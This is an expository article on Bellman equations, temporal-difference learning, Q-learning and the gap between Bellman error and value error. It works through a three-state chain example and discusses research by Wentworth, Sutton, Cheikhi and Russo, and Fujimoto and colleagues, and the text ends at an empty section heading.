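# Bellman equations and self-consistency targets in the training of coherent value functions

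## Value functions, the Bellman equation and what coherence means here

A value function estimates how well things will go from a given situation onward. A chess program has one if it turns a position into a probability of winning, and a navigation app has something close to one when it shows the minutes left to a destination. These estimates constrain one another. If the app shows forty minutes and the next five go as predicted, it should show thirty-five. If it shows fifty instead, at least one of the estimates was wrong. A value function is coherent when its estimates fit together like this in every situation. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses this condition in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from numerical rewards. Much of the field consists of methods for training neural networks to come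 closer to satisfying the equation.

### States, policies and values

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by five components. The first two are a set of states, such as the positions of a car or the conditions of a patient, and a set of actions, such as steering directions or medications. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A discount factor γ (gamma), at least 0 and below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include whatever from the past still matters.

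The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the agent looks. The usual measure is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, possibly at random. Under a fixed policy, every state s has a value V(s), the expected sum of discounted rewards from s onward. Q(s, a) is the same expected sum when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy after that. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might pick.

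A three-state example is enough to check most of what follows by hand. The states s1, s2 and s3 are in a row, and the only action moves the agent to the right. Leaving s3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode; the other moves give no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values of s3, s2 and s1 are 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

### The Bellman equation

There are two ways to arrive at the 0.81. One is to use the definition and discount the final reward twice. The other is to look only at the neighbour: moving from s1 pays nothing and leads to a state worth 0.9, and 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The Bellman equation for a fixed policy is that second calculation, written for any state:

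V(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and E is an average over the policy's action and s′. The equation holds for true values because the discounted total reward from now on is the present reward plus γ times the discounted total from the next step on.

For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average over the policy's choices. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the form for state values, and Chen and colleagues give the form for Q:

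V(s) = max over a of E[ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

In the chain, the two kinds of equation are the same because each state has only one action. Suppose s1 also has an exit action that pays 0.5 immediately and ends the episode. An agent that chooses each action at s1 with equal probability gets 0.655 on average. The optimal agent continues along the chain because 0.81 is more than 0.5, so the optimal value of s1 is still 0.81.

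### Why the equation has only one solution

The right-hand side of the equation also defines a procedure, called the Bellman operator, that turns any table of guesses, one per state, into a new table. Each new entry is the reward plus the discounted guess for the next state. The true value function is a fixed point of the operator, meaning that the operator returns it unchanged.

The operator is useful because it shrinks errors. Suppose the largest gap between two tables at any state is d. If we apply the operator to both and subtract, the rewards cancel because they are the same in both, leaving at each state γ times an average of the gaps at the next states. An average cannot exceed its largest entry, so no gap is now bigger than γd. The version with a maximum also needs the fact that the maxima of two lists differ by no more than the largest entry-by-entry difference between them. This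 property is called γ-contraction, and Chen and colleagues give this proof for Q.

The solution is also unique. Suppose two tables both satisfy the equation, and let d be the gap between them. Applying the operator changes neither table, so the gap stays d. But the operator also shrinks the gap to at most γd, and since γ < 1, d must be zero.

Contraction also yields an algorithm, value iteration: start from any guess and keep applying the operator. After k rounds the largest error is at most γᵏ times what it was at the start. In the chain, starting from zeros, it goes like this:

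| Round | s1 | s2 | s3 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The reward enters at s3 and its effect moves back one state per round. Chen and colleagues derive a general bound under which cutting the error a hundredfold takes about 46 rounds at a discount of 0.9 and about 460 at 0.99, regardless of the number of states.

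This argument depends on two conditions. The procedure uses the true transition probabilities and rewards, which a learning system usually lacks. The equation must also hold at every state, because the largest gap is a maximum over all of them, and a dataset with missing transitions does not guarantee this.

### A value function as a cache

Contraction explains why agreement between neighbours determines the values, but not why agreement matters in an agent. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (Wentworth, 2024) approaches that question through caches, where programs store answers they have already worked out.

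Wentworth's introductory example is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Suppose a program stores the sequence, a fault overwrites part of it, and three neighbouring entries now read 3, 5 and 11. Since 3 + 5 is 8, we can tell from these three entries alone that something is wrong. Wentworth calls a cache coherent when every such small group of entries satisfies the relation it should. If every group does, and the first two entries are right, the whole sequence is right.

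He then builds a value function of the same kind. A player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns. On each turn the player may double the number if it is divisible by 5, add 2, subtract 1, or apply a rule that halves even numbers and sends odd n to 3n + 1. A move that would take the number out of this range does nothing. The score depends only on the final number and is read from a table of utilities. Finding the best play from scratch means following four branches per turn, or about a million lines of play over ten turns, while storing the value of each number at each time takes only 1,100 entries. Each entry can also be checked locally. From 23, the four moves lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so the value of holding 23 at time 5 must equal the highest of those four numbers' values at time 6.

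If all the checks pass and the last column matches the utilities, every entry is the best final score reachable from that number at that time. The player can then get the best result ten steps away by looking one step ahead at each move and picking the highest entry. Wentworth thinks this is the purpose of coherence, because local agreements between entries add up to optimisation of a distant outcome.

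The utilities enter only in the last column, which Wentworth calls the boundary condition. Every other check is the same whatever the player's goal. In the chain, the boundary condition is the reward on leaving s3. The values 1.62, 1.8 and 2 agree with each other and are correct for a reward of 2. With a reward of 1, they fail only the check at s3.

Suppose instead that the wrong value is in the middle, so s2 has the value 0.5 and the others are correct. The check at s2 fails by 0.4, because the right-hand side is 0.9. The check at s1 also fails, by 0.36, even though the value of s1 is right. The gap between the two sides of the equation is called the Bellman error. A failed check, where this error is nonzero, therefore shows that a value nearby is wrong, but not which one.

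Wentworth uses these conditions to test a trained system that always picks the action with the highest learned value. If the system's values break the conditions, he concludes, it does not maximise any utility function over end states. As stated, this seems too strong, because behaviour depends only on how the options rank. In the version of the chain where an exit at s1 gives a reward of 0.5, suppose the stored value of s2 is 0.6 instead of 0.9. The agent then values walking on at 0.54, so it still walks on and collects the full reward. If the stored value is 0.5, it values walking on at 0.45 and takes the exit. Both tables are incoherent, but only the second reduces the agent's reward.

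His test for policies avoids this problem because it starts from behaviour and looks for any coherent value function that fits it. Suppose an agent trades whichever food it starts with: a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, or a pizza for a cookie. A value function that fits these trades must value the carrot above the cookie, the pizza above the carrot and the cookie above the pizza, which is impossible. Allowing ties and giving all three the same value avoids the contradiction. But with enough such cycles, everything ends up with the same value, and a constant value function fits any behaviour.

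### Free rewards make coherence trivial

In the number game nothing pays until the end. Drop that restriction, let the reward at each step be whatever one likes, and the test collapses. Rearranging the Bellman equation for a chain of states gives

r(s) = V(s) − γ V(s′)

so any values at all have rewards that make them coherent. Give s1, s2 and s3 the arbitrary values 5, 0 and 3. Rewards of 5, −2.7 and 3 satisfy the equation at every state.

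The same trick works with choices and chance in the picture. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) starts from an arbitrary continuous Q and defines

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Substituting R into the optimality equation returns Q. Because the Bellman optimality operator is a contraction, Q is the only solution and therefore the optimal Q-function for that reward. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) shows that, for a fixed policy, there is a one-to-one correspondence between reward functions and Q-functions. Its method therefore learns a Q-function directly from people's preferences between behaviours, without training a separate reward model, because the Q-function already determines the reward.

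Wentworth accepts the point. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), he proves a result for deterministic settings with no reward before the final state, and he calls the assumption about reward "load-bearing". In these settings, some policies can be optimal only if every final state has the same score. His example is a policy that never moves, in a world where every state can be reached from every other in one step. Staying in a state is optimal only if no other state is better, and since the policy stays put everywhere, all states must be equally good. The theorem fails if rewards can come earlier, because any policy can then be made optimal by rewarding whatever it does at each step by enough to outweigh everything that follows.

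Calling a value function coherent means little until someone has specified the reward, or the end-state goal, that it is supposed to be coherent for. This requirement is easy to meet in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the designer supplies the reward. It matters much more for someone who finds a system already running and wants to infer from its behaviour whether it is pursuing a distant goal.

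Steven Byrnes, whose *Consequentialism & corrigibility* separates preferences over future states from other preferences, objected in the comments that Wentworth leaves too little room between the long-range planner and the rock. A person can want to get out of debt eventually and also want to act with integrity all along, and things can be pleasant or unpleasant right now. This seems correct, and such a person may well fail the end-state test while exactly satisfying the Bellman equation for a reward that counts the present. But the part of the reward that concerns the present has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise it could be adjusted to account for any inconsistency.

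Another commenter noticed that passing the end-state test also depends on the environment. If the possible histories form a tree, so that paths never rejoin after they split, every deterministic policy passes. We can show this by starting each end point's score at 1 and halving it for every step on the way there that departs from the policy. From any point in the tree, following the policy then leads to a higher score than departing from it, so the policy is optimal for those scores. Text generation forms such a tree if the state is the whole sequence so far and each action appends a token, so any language model counts as coherent on that description. Circular preferences can only show up where different paths lead back to the same choice.

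Wentworth also acknowledges that the 2024 post on caches leaves out chance and approximation. It offers only the intuition that the arguments should "weaken well". Chance in the transitions is a mild problem, because the Bellman equation already averages over next states. Uncertainty about the agent's current state is worse, and Wentworth writes in the theorem post that it completely destroys the proof, because a value function over earlier states no longer makes sense. For approximation, he sketches an argument that if a policy is within a small margin of optimal, an inconsistent preference between two states shows only that their values are close, not that they are equal. The sketch does not cover a neural network whose values are only roughly consistent, which is the case that comes up in practice.

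### Planning at decision time, or training beforehand

The agreement can come from either of two kinds of planning. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes decision-time planning, in which an agent uses a model of its environment to choose better actions while acting, from background planning, in which it uses the model to improve itself when it is not acting. Its examples of decision-time planning are DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero and the control agent PlaNet.

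An agent at s1 that plans in this way runs its model forward, finds the reward three moves on, and works back to get values of 1, then 0.9, then 0.81. The values are consistent because the agent computed each from the one after it. If the model is wrong, the values will be wrong but still consistent. The agent has to repeat this work at each decision, and the work grows quickly with depth, as the million lines of play in Wentworth's ten-turn game suggest. Planners usually stop the search early and use learned values for the positions where they stopped, so they still depend on earlier training. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon worked like that, and searching deeper gave it better moves but took longer.

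Training does the work in advance, so a network that has learned the chain outputs 0.81 for s1 in a single pass, with no model or search. However, its architecture does not force that output to be 0.9 times its output for s2, so the two are consistent only to the extent that training has made them so. The convergence guarantee for value iteration does not apply, because it assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and an exact update of each one. The usual substitute for the exact update is the temporal-difference update, which uses a single observed step to move the estimate for the state the agent left toward the reward plus the discounted estimate for the state it reached.

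## Temporal-difference learning, step by step

When the agent leaves state s, receives a reward r and arrives in s′, the target for s is r + γV(s′). The temporal-difference update (TD for short) is then:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

The step size α (alpha), above 0 and at most 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. The bracketed term is the TD error. Only the entry for s changes. When a step ends the episode, there is no next state, so the target is just the reward. This basic method is called TD(0).

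The target differs from the right-hand side of the Bellman equation in two ways. First, it uses the next state that occurred instead of an average over all possible next states. This makes the target noisy, but small update steps average out the noise. Second, it uses the current estimate of V(s′) instead of the true value, which is called bootstrapping, so the target is wrong for as long as that estimate is wrong.

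Suppose an agent walks along the three-state chain with all estimates at zero, a discount of 0.9 and a step size of 0.5. On the first pass, leaving s1 or s2 gives no reward and leads to a state with an estimate of zero, so the estimates for s1 and s2 don't change. Leaving s3 gives a reward of 1, so its estimate moves to 0.5. On the second pass, the target for s2 is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its estimate moves to 0.225. The estimate for s1 is still zero because the agent updated s1 before s2. It first changes on the third pass, when it moves halfway to a target of 0.9 × 0.225.

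| Pass | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10125 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The reward's effect spreads back one state per pass, as it did in value iteration, but each update now moves an estimate only halfway to its target. The estimate for s1 takes 14 passes to come within 1% of 0.81. Fewer passes are needed if the agent stores the episode and then updates s3, s2 and s1 in that order. A single pass then brings the estimate for s1 to 0.10125, but the agent can't learn until the episode is over.

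For a fixed policy and a table of values, TD(0) converges to the true values if the agent keeps visiting every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

### Holding the target still

A neural network has no separate entry for each state. It computes V(s; w) from weights w that all states share, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared TD error. The weights appear in both the estimate and the target, so ordinary gradient descent would change both. TD treats the target as a constant and differentiates only the estimate:

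w ← w + α [ r + γ V(s′; w) − V(s; w) ] ∇V(s; w)

Here ∇V(s; w) is the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises the estimate for s fastest. The rule is called a semi-gradient rule because it leaves out the gradient of the target.

The omitted part of the gradient would pull the later estimate toward the earlier one. On the second pass along the chain, the agent moves from s2, whose estimate is 0, to s3, whose estimate is 0.5. The semi-gradient update raises s2 to 0.225. The full gradient would also lower s3 from 0.5 to 0.2975, although its true value is 1. The later state is closer to the reward and usually has the better estimate, so it makes sense to correct only the earlier one.

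In a deterministic chain, this mistake only slows learning, because both rules end at the same values. When transitions are random, the full gradient can converge to the wrong values. Suppose A leads to B or C with equal probability, B then gives a reward of 1, and C gives 0. The true values of A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 0. With these values, the TD error on leaving A is always 0.5 in size, so the squared TD errors add up to 0.25 per episode even though every value is right. Setting B to 0.75 and C to 0.25 spreads the error over two steps and halves that total. Full gradient descent on the squared TD error converges to these values, while the semi-gradient converges to the true ones.

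The semi-gradient is generally not the gradient of any loss, so steady progress isn't guaranteed, and with some networks and datasets the estimates diverge. One problem is that raising V(s) in a network usually raises V(s′) too, since nearby states share weights, so the target moves away as the estimate approaches it.

A target network reduces this problem. It is a delayed copy of the main network that computes the targets while training changes only the original. The main weights periodically overwrite the copy, perhaps after thousands of updates. Between overwrites, training is ordinary regression onto fixed targets. *Reinforcement Learning* identifies target networks and experience replay as the two ideas that stabilised deep Q-networks, which learned to play Atari games from pixels. In experience replay, the agent stores past transitions and trains on random samples of them.

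Suppose the target network starts at zero for every state on the chain and each regression runs to completion. The first regression raises the value of s3 to 1 and leaves the others at zero. After a refresh, the second raises s2 to 0.9, and after another refresh, the third raises s1 to 0.81. These are exactly the rounds of value iteration. The target network makes training more like repeated application of the Bellman operator, which has a convergence proof, but it adds no information about the values.

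Fitted Q-evaluation makes that structure explicit for a fixed dataset and a fixed policy π. Starting from some Q₀, each round computes a target for every recorded transition,

y = r + γ × (average of Qₖ(s′, a′) over the actions a′ that π would choose)

and then fits a new function Qₖ₊₁ to those targets by regression. The actions a′ come from π and not from the dataset, so the method can evaluate one policy on data that another policy gathered. Learning of this kind is off-policy. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, describe batch TD for state values as the same loop of refitting to the previous estimate. With a table, the result satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, but for the transition frequencies and average rewards in the data, which may differ from the real ones.

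### SARSA and Q-learning

An agent with no model of its environment cannot choose actions from V alone, because it does not know which action leads to which state. It needs Q. SARSA applies the TD update to pairs of a state and an action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The action a′ is the one the agent actually takes next. The name lists the five things the update uses: state, action, reward, state, action. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, replaces Q(s′, a′) with the largest Q-value available at s′:

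Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum in Q-learning's target changes which Bellman equation the values come to satisfy. We can see this by adding a state s0 that leads into s1, in the version of the chain where an exit at s1 pays 0.5. If the agent chooses at random between walking on and leaving, SARSA gives s0 a value of 0.9 × 0.655, or about 0.59, which is correct for how the agent actually behaves. Q-learning gives s0 a value of 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, which is correct for an agent that always walks on, even though this one keeps choosing at random. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, meaning the agent can explore while it learns about the best policy.

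Whether this is an advantage depends on how the agent behaves while it learns. In a grid problem called cliff walking, the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for stepping off a cliff, and it makes a random move one time in ten. Q-learning finds the values of the shortest route, which runs right along the edge, so the random moves sometimes take the agent off the cliff. SARSA's values take the random moves into account, so the agent learns a longer route away from the edge and collects more reward during training.

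When the values are stored in a table, Q-learning converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink suitably. SARSA converges to them only if the agent also gradually stops choosing actions at random.

Taking the maximum of noisy estimates tends to overestimate value. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0, and each estimate is independently off by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +0.1 three times out of four, so on average the maximum is 0.05 too high. Bootstrapping then passes this excess back to earlier states. Double Q-learning removes most of this bias by keeping two separate estimates, using one to pick the action and the other to value it. The maximum can also select an action that rarely appears in the data, which is a serious problem when learning from a fixed dataset.

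### Between one step and the final outcome

TD(0) bootstraps from the value estimate one step ahead. At the other extreme, Monte Carlo learning uses the actual discounted reward up to the end of the episode as its target, with no bootstrapping. Monte Carlo learns faster on the chain. After three passes with a step size of 0.5, its estimates are 0.709, 0.788 and 0.875, against 0.101, 0.45 and 0.875 for TD(0). But the chain has no randomness, so the outcome of a single episode is the exact value. When outcomes vary a lot, a single one can be far from the true value.

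The n-step return is a compromise. It adds up n observed rewards and bootstraps from the state after them:

r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₙ + γⁿ V(state n steps later)

With n = 1, the n-step target is the TD(0) target, and once n extends past the end of the episode, it is the Monte Carlo target. A larger n gives less weight to the network's own estimates. The largest error of the expected n-step return, over all states, is at most γⁿ times the largest error of the estimates it bootstraps from. But including more rewards also adds randomness, and in simple tests an intermediate n tends to do best.

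TD(λ) takes a weighted average of all the n-step returns instead of choosing one. The n-step return gets weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹, and the full outcome gets the remaining weight. At s1, which is three steps from the end, λ = 0.5 gives a weight of 0.5 to the one-step return, 0.25 to the two-step return and 0.25 to the outcome. With all estimates at zero, the target for s1 is 0.25 × 0.81, so its estimate already changes on the first pass. TD(λ) is the same as TD(0) when λ = 0 and Monte Carlo when λ = 1.

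A learner can do this without waiting for the end of the episode. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988), which introduced TD(λ), starts from the fact that a prediction's error is the sum of all later changes in prediction. If successive predictions are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 and the outcome is 1, the first was too low by 0.5, and the changes of +0.1, −0.2 and +0.6 add up to 0.5. The learner can therefore apply each change to all earlier predictions as soon as it occurs. Sutton proves that for linear predictions this procedure, TD(1), gives the same total weight change per sequence as supervised learning on the outcome. A smaller λ reduces the correction by a factor of λ for each step back in time. To track these corrections, the learner needs only one running total per weight, called the eligibility trace.

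### Sutton's random walk

Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program used temporal-difference learning before it had that name, correcting its evaluation of one position by comparing it with the evaluation of the next. Sutton later studied the method on its own, as a general way of making predictions. He proved that the expected predictions of linear TD(0) converge to the correct values for processes that are certain to end, provided the step size is small enough and the inputs that represent the states are linearly independent.

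Sutton tested the method on a row of seven states, A to G. Each walk starts in the middle and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches one of the ends. The task is to predict the probability of finishing at G, which rises from 1/6 at B to 5/6 at F. He generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and trained on them with seven values of λ.

When Sutton presented each training set repeatedly until the weights stopped changing, the error was highest at λ = 1 and lowest at λ = 0. The gap was modest, with average errors between about 0.19 and 0.25 in the corrected chart published in an *Erratum*. The result was still surprising, because λ = 1 corresponds to supervised learning on the outcomes, which minimises error on the training set. But minimising that error does not necessarily give the best predictions on new data. Sutton proved that TD(0) under repeated presentation converges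 to the predictions that would be exactly right if the most likely model of the process, given the data, were the true one.

When each set was presented only once, λ = 1 was again the worst, but the best value was about 0.3. TD(0) learned slowly, as in the chain, because one presentation carries an outcome back by only one state.

Sutton uses a game to explain TD's advantage over supervised learning. Suppose a player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. The player reaches a new position, moves from there to the bad one and then happens to win. Supervised learning pairs the new position with the win, while TD pairs it with the bad position and so estimates about a 10% chance of winning. TD's estimate is better because the win was luck.

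### How much data consistency saves

The gain in this game comes from the value of the bad position, which is based on many games, most of which never passed through the new position. Cheikhi and Russo prove a version of this for a table of states and a large set of independent trajectories.

Their introductory example is a website that tests 100 versions of a page. Some visitors click through to a checkout, and a few of those buy. The direct method estimates each version's value from the purchases of its own visitors. TD multiplies the version's click rate by the purchase rate at the checkout, which it estimates using visitors from all 100 versions.

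To compute the general measure for a state s, Cheikhi and Russo take each state that can follow s and find the fraction of all visits there that come after a visit to s. They average these fractions, with more weight on states that a trajectory from s visits often and where the next step is more random. They prove that, as the data grow, this average equals TD's mean squared error divided by that of the direct method, so a value of 1 means TD gives no gain over the direct method.

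Suppose one visitor in ten clicks, one in ten of those who click buys, and all versions get equal traffic. The formula then gives 0.1, so TD's squared error is a tenth of the direct method's. Pooling checkout data across 100 versions doesn't reduce the error to a hundredth, because each version's click rate still has to be estimated from its own visitors.

The layered chain shows the same effect over a long horizon. It has 119 layers of five states, and each state leads to a random state in the next layer. Assume for simplicity that all five states in a layer are equally likely and that every step adds the same amount of noise, σ². With 2,000 trajectories, about 400 start from each first-layer state. The direct method averages the total reward of those 400, so its squared error is 119σ²/400, or about 0.30σ². TD also has only 400 trajectories for the first step, but all 2,000 contribute to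 the other 118:

σ²/400 + 118σ²/2,000 ≈ 0.06σ²

The ratio is 4.8. It approaches 5, the width of the layer, as the chain gets longer and the first step matters less. With only two layers it would be 1.7. In simulations with random transition probabilities and rewards, Cheikhi and Russo found about a fivefold reduction.

The gain is much larger for the difference in value between two first-layer states, which an agent needs to compare two actions. TD uses the same later estimates for both states, so their errors cancel and only the noise of the first step remains. With the direct method, both estimates contain the noise of all 119 steps. In the simulations, TD's squared error for the difference was up to 100 times smaller and did not grow with the length of the chain.

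At the other end of the range, the gain is zero when trajectories from different starting states never meet before they terminate. Each later state is then reached from only one starting state, so the two methods give identical estimates. Whether trajectories meet depends on what counts as a state. If the checkout state includes the version of the page that the visitor saw, visits from different versions are no longer pooled. The same happens in a table when each state contains the entire history, as a language model's token sequence does. A network might still pool similar histories, but the theorem does not cover that case.

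Leaving out the history can also cause errors. Suppose two versions have the same click rate and equal traffic, but everyone who clicks through from the first buys and nobody from the second does. If both lead to a single checkout state, TD gives them the same value, halfway between their true values. Both estimates are wrong, even though they satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on the data.

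## What a small Bellman error does and does not show

The merged checkout state had wrong values that satisfied the Bellman equation exactly on the data. Such cases matter because a learner can usually compute only the Bellman error. Users of a value function care about the value error, but computing it requires the true values, which the learner is still trying to find. If the Bellman error is zero at every state, contraction guarantees that the value error is zero too. In practice the Bellman error is small but not zero, and the learner can check it only at the states in its data.

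### How the two errors are related

For a fixed policy, let Δ(s) be the value error at s, meaning the learned value minus the true one. Let ε(s) be the Bellman error, the learned value minus E[ r + γV(s′) ]. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, so we can subtract their equation from the learned one. The rewards cancel, which leaves

ε(s) = Δ(s) − γ E[ Δ(s′) ]

The Bellman error at a state is its value error minus the discounted expected value error at the next state. In the chain with the wrong value at s2, that state had a value error of −0.4 and the others had none. The formula gives Bellman errors of −0.4 at s2 and 0 − 0.9 × (−0.4) = 0.36 at s1, which match the two failed checks.

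The Bellman error is the difference between a state's value and its target, which is computed from the next state's value, so any error that neighbouring states share mostly cancels. In a task that never ends, with a discount of 0.99, if every value is too high by 1, the Bellman error is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 everywhere. If each value is instead too high or too low by 1 at random, neighbouring errors have the same sign half the time, giving a Bellman error of 0.01, and opposite signs the other half, giving 1.99. The average Bellman error is then 1, a hundred times larger, although every value is still off by 1. A function whose values are all too high by 100 also has a Bellman error of 1.

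We can also solve for the value error. Rearranging the identity gives Δ(s) = ε(s) + γ E[ Δ(s′) ], and substituting the same expression for Δ(s′), then for the state after it, and so on, gives

Δ(s) = E[ ε(s₀) + γ ε(s₁) + γ² ε(s₂) + … ]

where s₀ is s and the later states are the ones the policy goes on to visit. This is the formula for a value function with Bellman errors in place of rewards. Errors of alternating sign mostly cancel in the sum. Errors of the same sign add up, and a steady error of 1 adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100.

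In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) turn the two formulas into limits on the value error. If the average absolute Bellman error is 1 and the discount is 0.99, the average absolute value error lies between 1/1.99, about 0.5, and 100. The constant bias of 100 reaches the upper limit. Two states that lead to each other reach the lower limit if one value is 0.5025 too high and the other is 0.5025 too low. The limits hold exactly for the largest errors over all states. For averages, the upper limit requires weighting states by a distribution that stays the same from one step to the next, such as the policy's long-run visit frequencies. Fujimoto and colleagues state it for discounted visit frequencies, but there it can fail if a Bellman error occurs only late in a long episode.

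A range this wide makes the Bellman error nearly useless for ranking two value functions, even with complete data. Incomplete data make it even less useful.

### When the data leave out a transition

If the log of the three-state chain is missing the last transition, it contains only the moves from s1 to s2 and from s2 to s3, both with no reward. The values 0.81c, 0.9c and c for s1, s2 and s3 then satisfy the Bellman equations at s1 and s2 for every c, because 0.81c = 0.9 × 0.9c and 0.9c = 0.9 × c. The true values have c = 1, but c = 0 and c = 1,000 also give a Bellman error of exactly zero on this log. The missing transition carried the reward, which was the boundary condition that determined c.

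Fujimoto and colleagues prove the general version: if the policy, starting from a state and action in the dataset, can reach a state and action that the dataset lacks, then some functions have zero Bellman error on all the data but an arbitrarily large value error on some of it. The Bellman error can also be nonzero where the values are correct. If s1 and s2, the two states in the log, have their correct values and s3 has the value 0, the Bellman error at s2 is 0.9.

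If the values are stored in a table, a method that updates only the earlier state of each move, such as TD, would leave c at its initial value. In a neural network, c comes from what the network has learned about similar states. The result therefore depends on how training treats c, and two common methods treat it differently.

### Consistent and wrong on five simulated robots

Bellman residual minimisation follows the full gradient of the squared Bellman error, so it adjusts the estimates on both sides of the equation, whereas fitted Q-evaluation adjusts only the estimate for the earlier state. Fujimoto and colleagues compared the two methods on five standard control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which simulated bodies learn to move. They used each method to evaluate an expert policy that they had trained with the algorithm TD3.

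The data came from increasingly noisy versions of this expert. At noise level 0.5, the agent took a random action half the time and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to its other actions, which ranged from −1 to 1. Both the simulator and the expert were deterministic, so the TD error on a transition equaled the Bellman error.

The results below are for noise level 0.5. The Bellman error is a mean square, and the value error is a fraction of the policy's average true value.

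| Task | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 170 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 484 | 0.10 |

On HalfCheetah, residual minimisation had a Bellman error about 1,600 times smaller than fitted Q-evaluation, but its value error was twice as large. Fitted Q-evaluation was more accurate on every noisy dataset in all five tasks. As the noise on HalfCheetah rose from 0.1 to 0.5, residual minimisation's Bellman error fell from 2.02 to 0.09 while its value error rose from 0.36 to 0.50.

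The chain shows that a less consistent function can be more accurate. Suppose the log has only the move from s2 to s3, the estimate for s2 starts at 0, and the network has generalised well enough to give s3 its true value of 1. Fitted Q-evaluation keeps s3 at 1 and moves s2 to 0.9, which is correct. Residual minimisation changes both estimates. With a separate entry for each state, gradient descent stops at about 0.50 for s2 and 0.55 for s3. The equation holds, since 0.9 × 0.55 is about 0.50, but the estimate for s3 was correct before training and is now wrong.

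The robots' data had this gap almost everywhere, because the target for each recorded transition uses the action that the expert would take next. On noisy data, that exact action is practically never in the log. Residual minimisation could therefore give those actions whatever values made the equation hold. Fujimoto and colleagues found that its estimates were usually closer to the noisy policy's value than to the expert's, and tended towards zero. When they used it to evaluate a weaker, half-trained policy, it gave the same value on the noisiest datasets as it had for the expert, so its estimates there barely depended on which policy it was evaluating.

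Fitted Q-evaluation has to rely on generalisation too. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a round reduces the largest value error on the data if that error is larger than γ times the largest expected error in the next-state values. The network therefore has to generalise well during training, when its features may still be poor. A low training loss is also no better a sign of accuracy than a low Bellman error, because the two had nearly the same correlation with value error.

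A separate experiment shows that cancellation does harm even when no data are missing. The training data were a single 1,000-step HalfCheetah episode by the expert itself, so they contained every relevant transition. Residual minimisation had an average Bellman error of 0.41 and an average value error of 23.4. Monte Carlo learning, which never uses the Bellman equation, had a Bellman error of 2.76 and a value error of 2.75. The value errors of residual minimisation came in long runs of the same sign, and such errors largely cancel in the Bellman error. On Hopper, its value error was 77 times its Bellman error, not far from the limit of 100.

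The Bellman error is still useful when the data come from the policy under evaluation. The sum formula bounds the value error at a state by 1/(1 − γ) times the discount-weighted average of the absolute Bellman error over the states and actions that follow. Reducing the Bellman error along the policy's own path therefore lowers this bound. With a million transitions from the expert, residual minimisation had value errors between less than 0.01 and 0.16, which were competitive with those of fitted Q-evaluation but usually somewhat worse.

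Among functions trained by residual minimisation, Bellman error and value error were correlated at 0.74 to 0.99 on the expert's own data. On data with noise of only 0.1, the correlations were negative in all five tasks, from −0.46 to −0.83, so functions with smaller Bellman errors tended to have larger value errors. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the Bellman error is a usable objective on-policy but a poor one off-policy.

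Later work has mostly accepted this finding. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) repeats it in its literature review, along with an earlier result that the Bellman error is a poor guide for choosing a policy unless the data match the optimal policy's visits. It also cites small examples by Bruno Scherrer showing that neither residual minimisation nor TD(0) is always better.

### Residual minimisation in a random world

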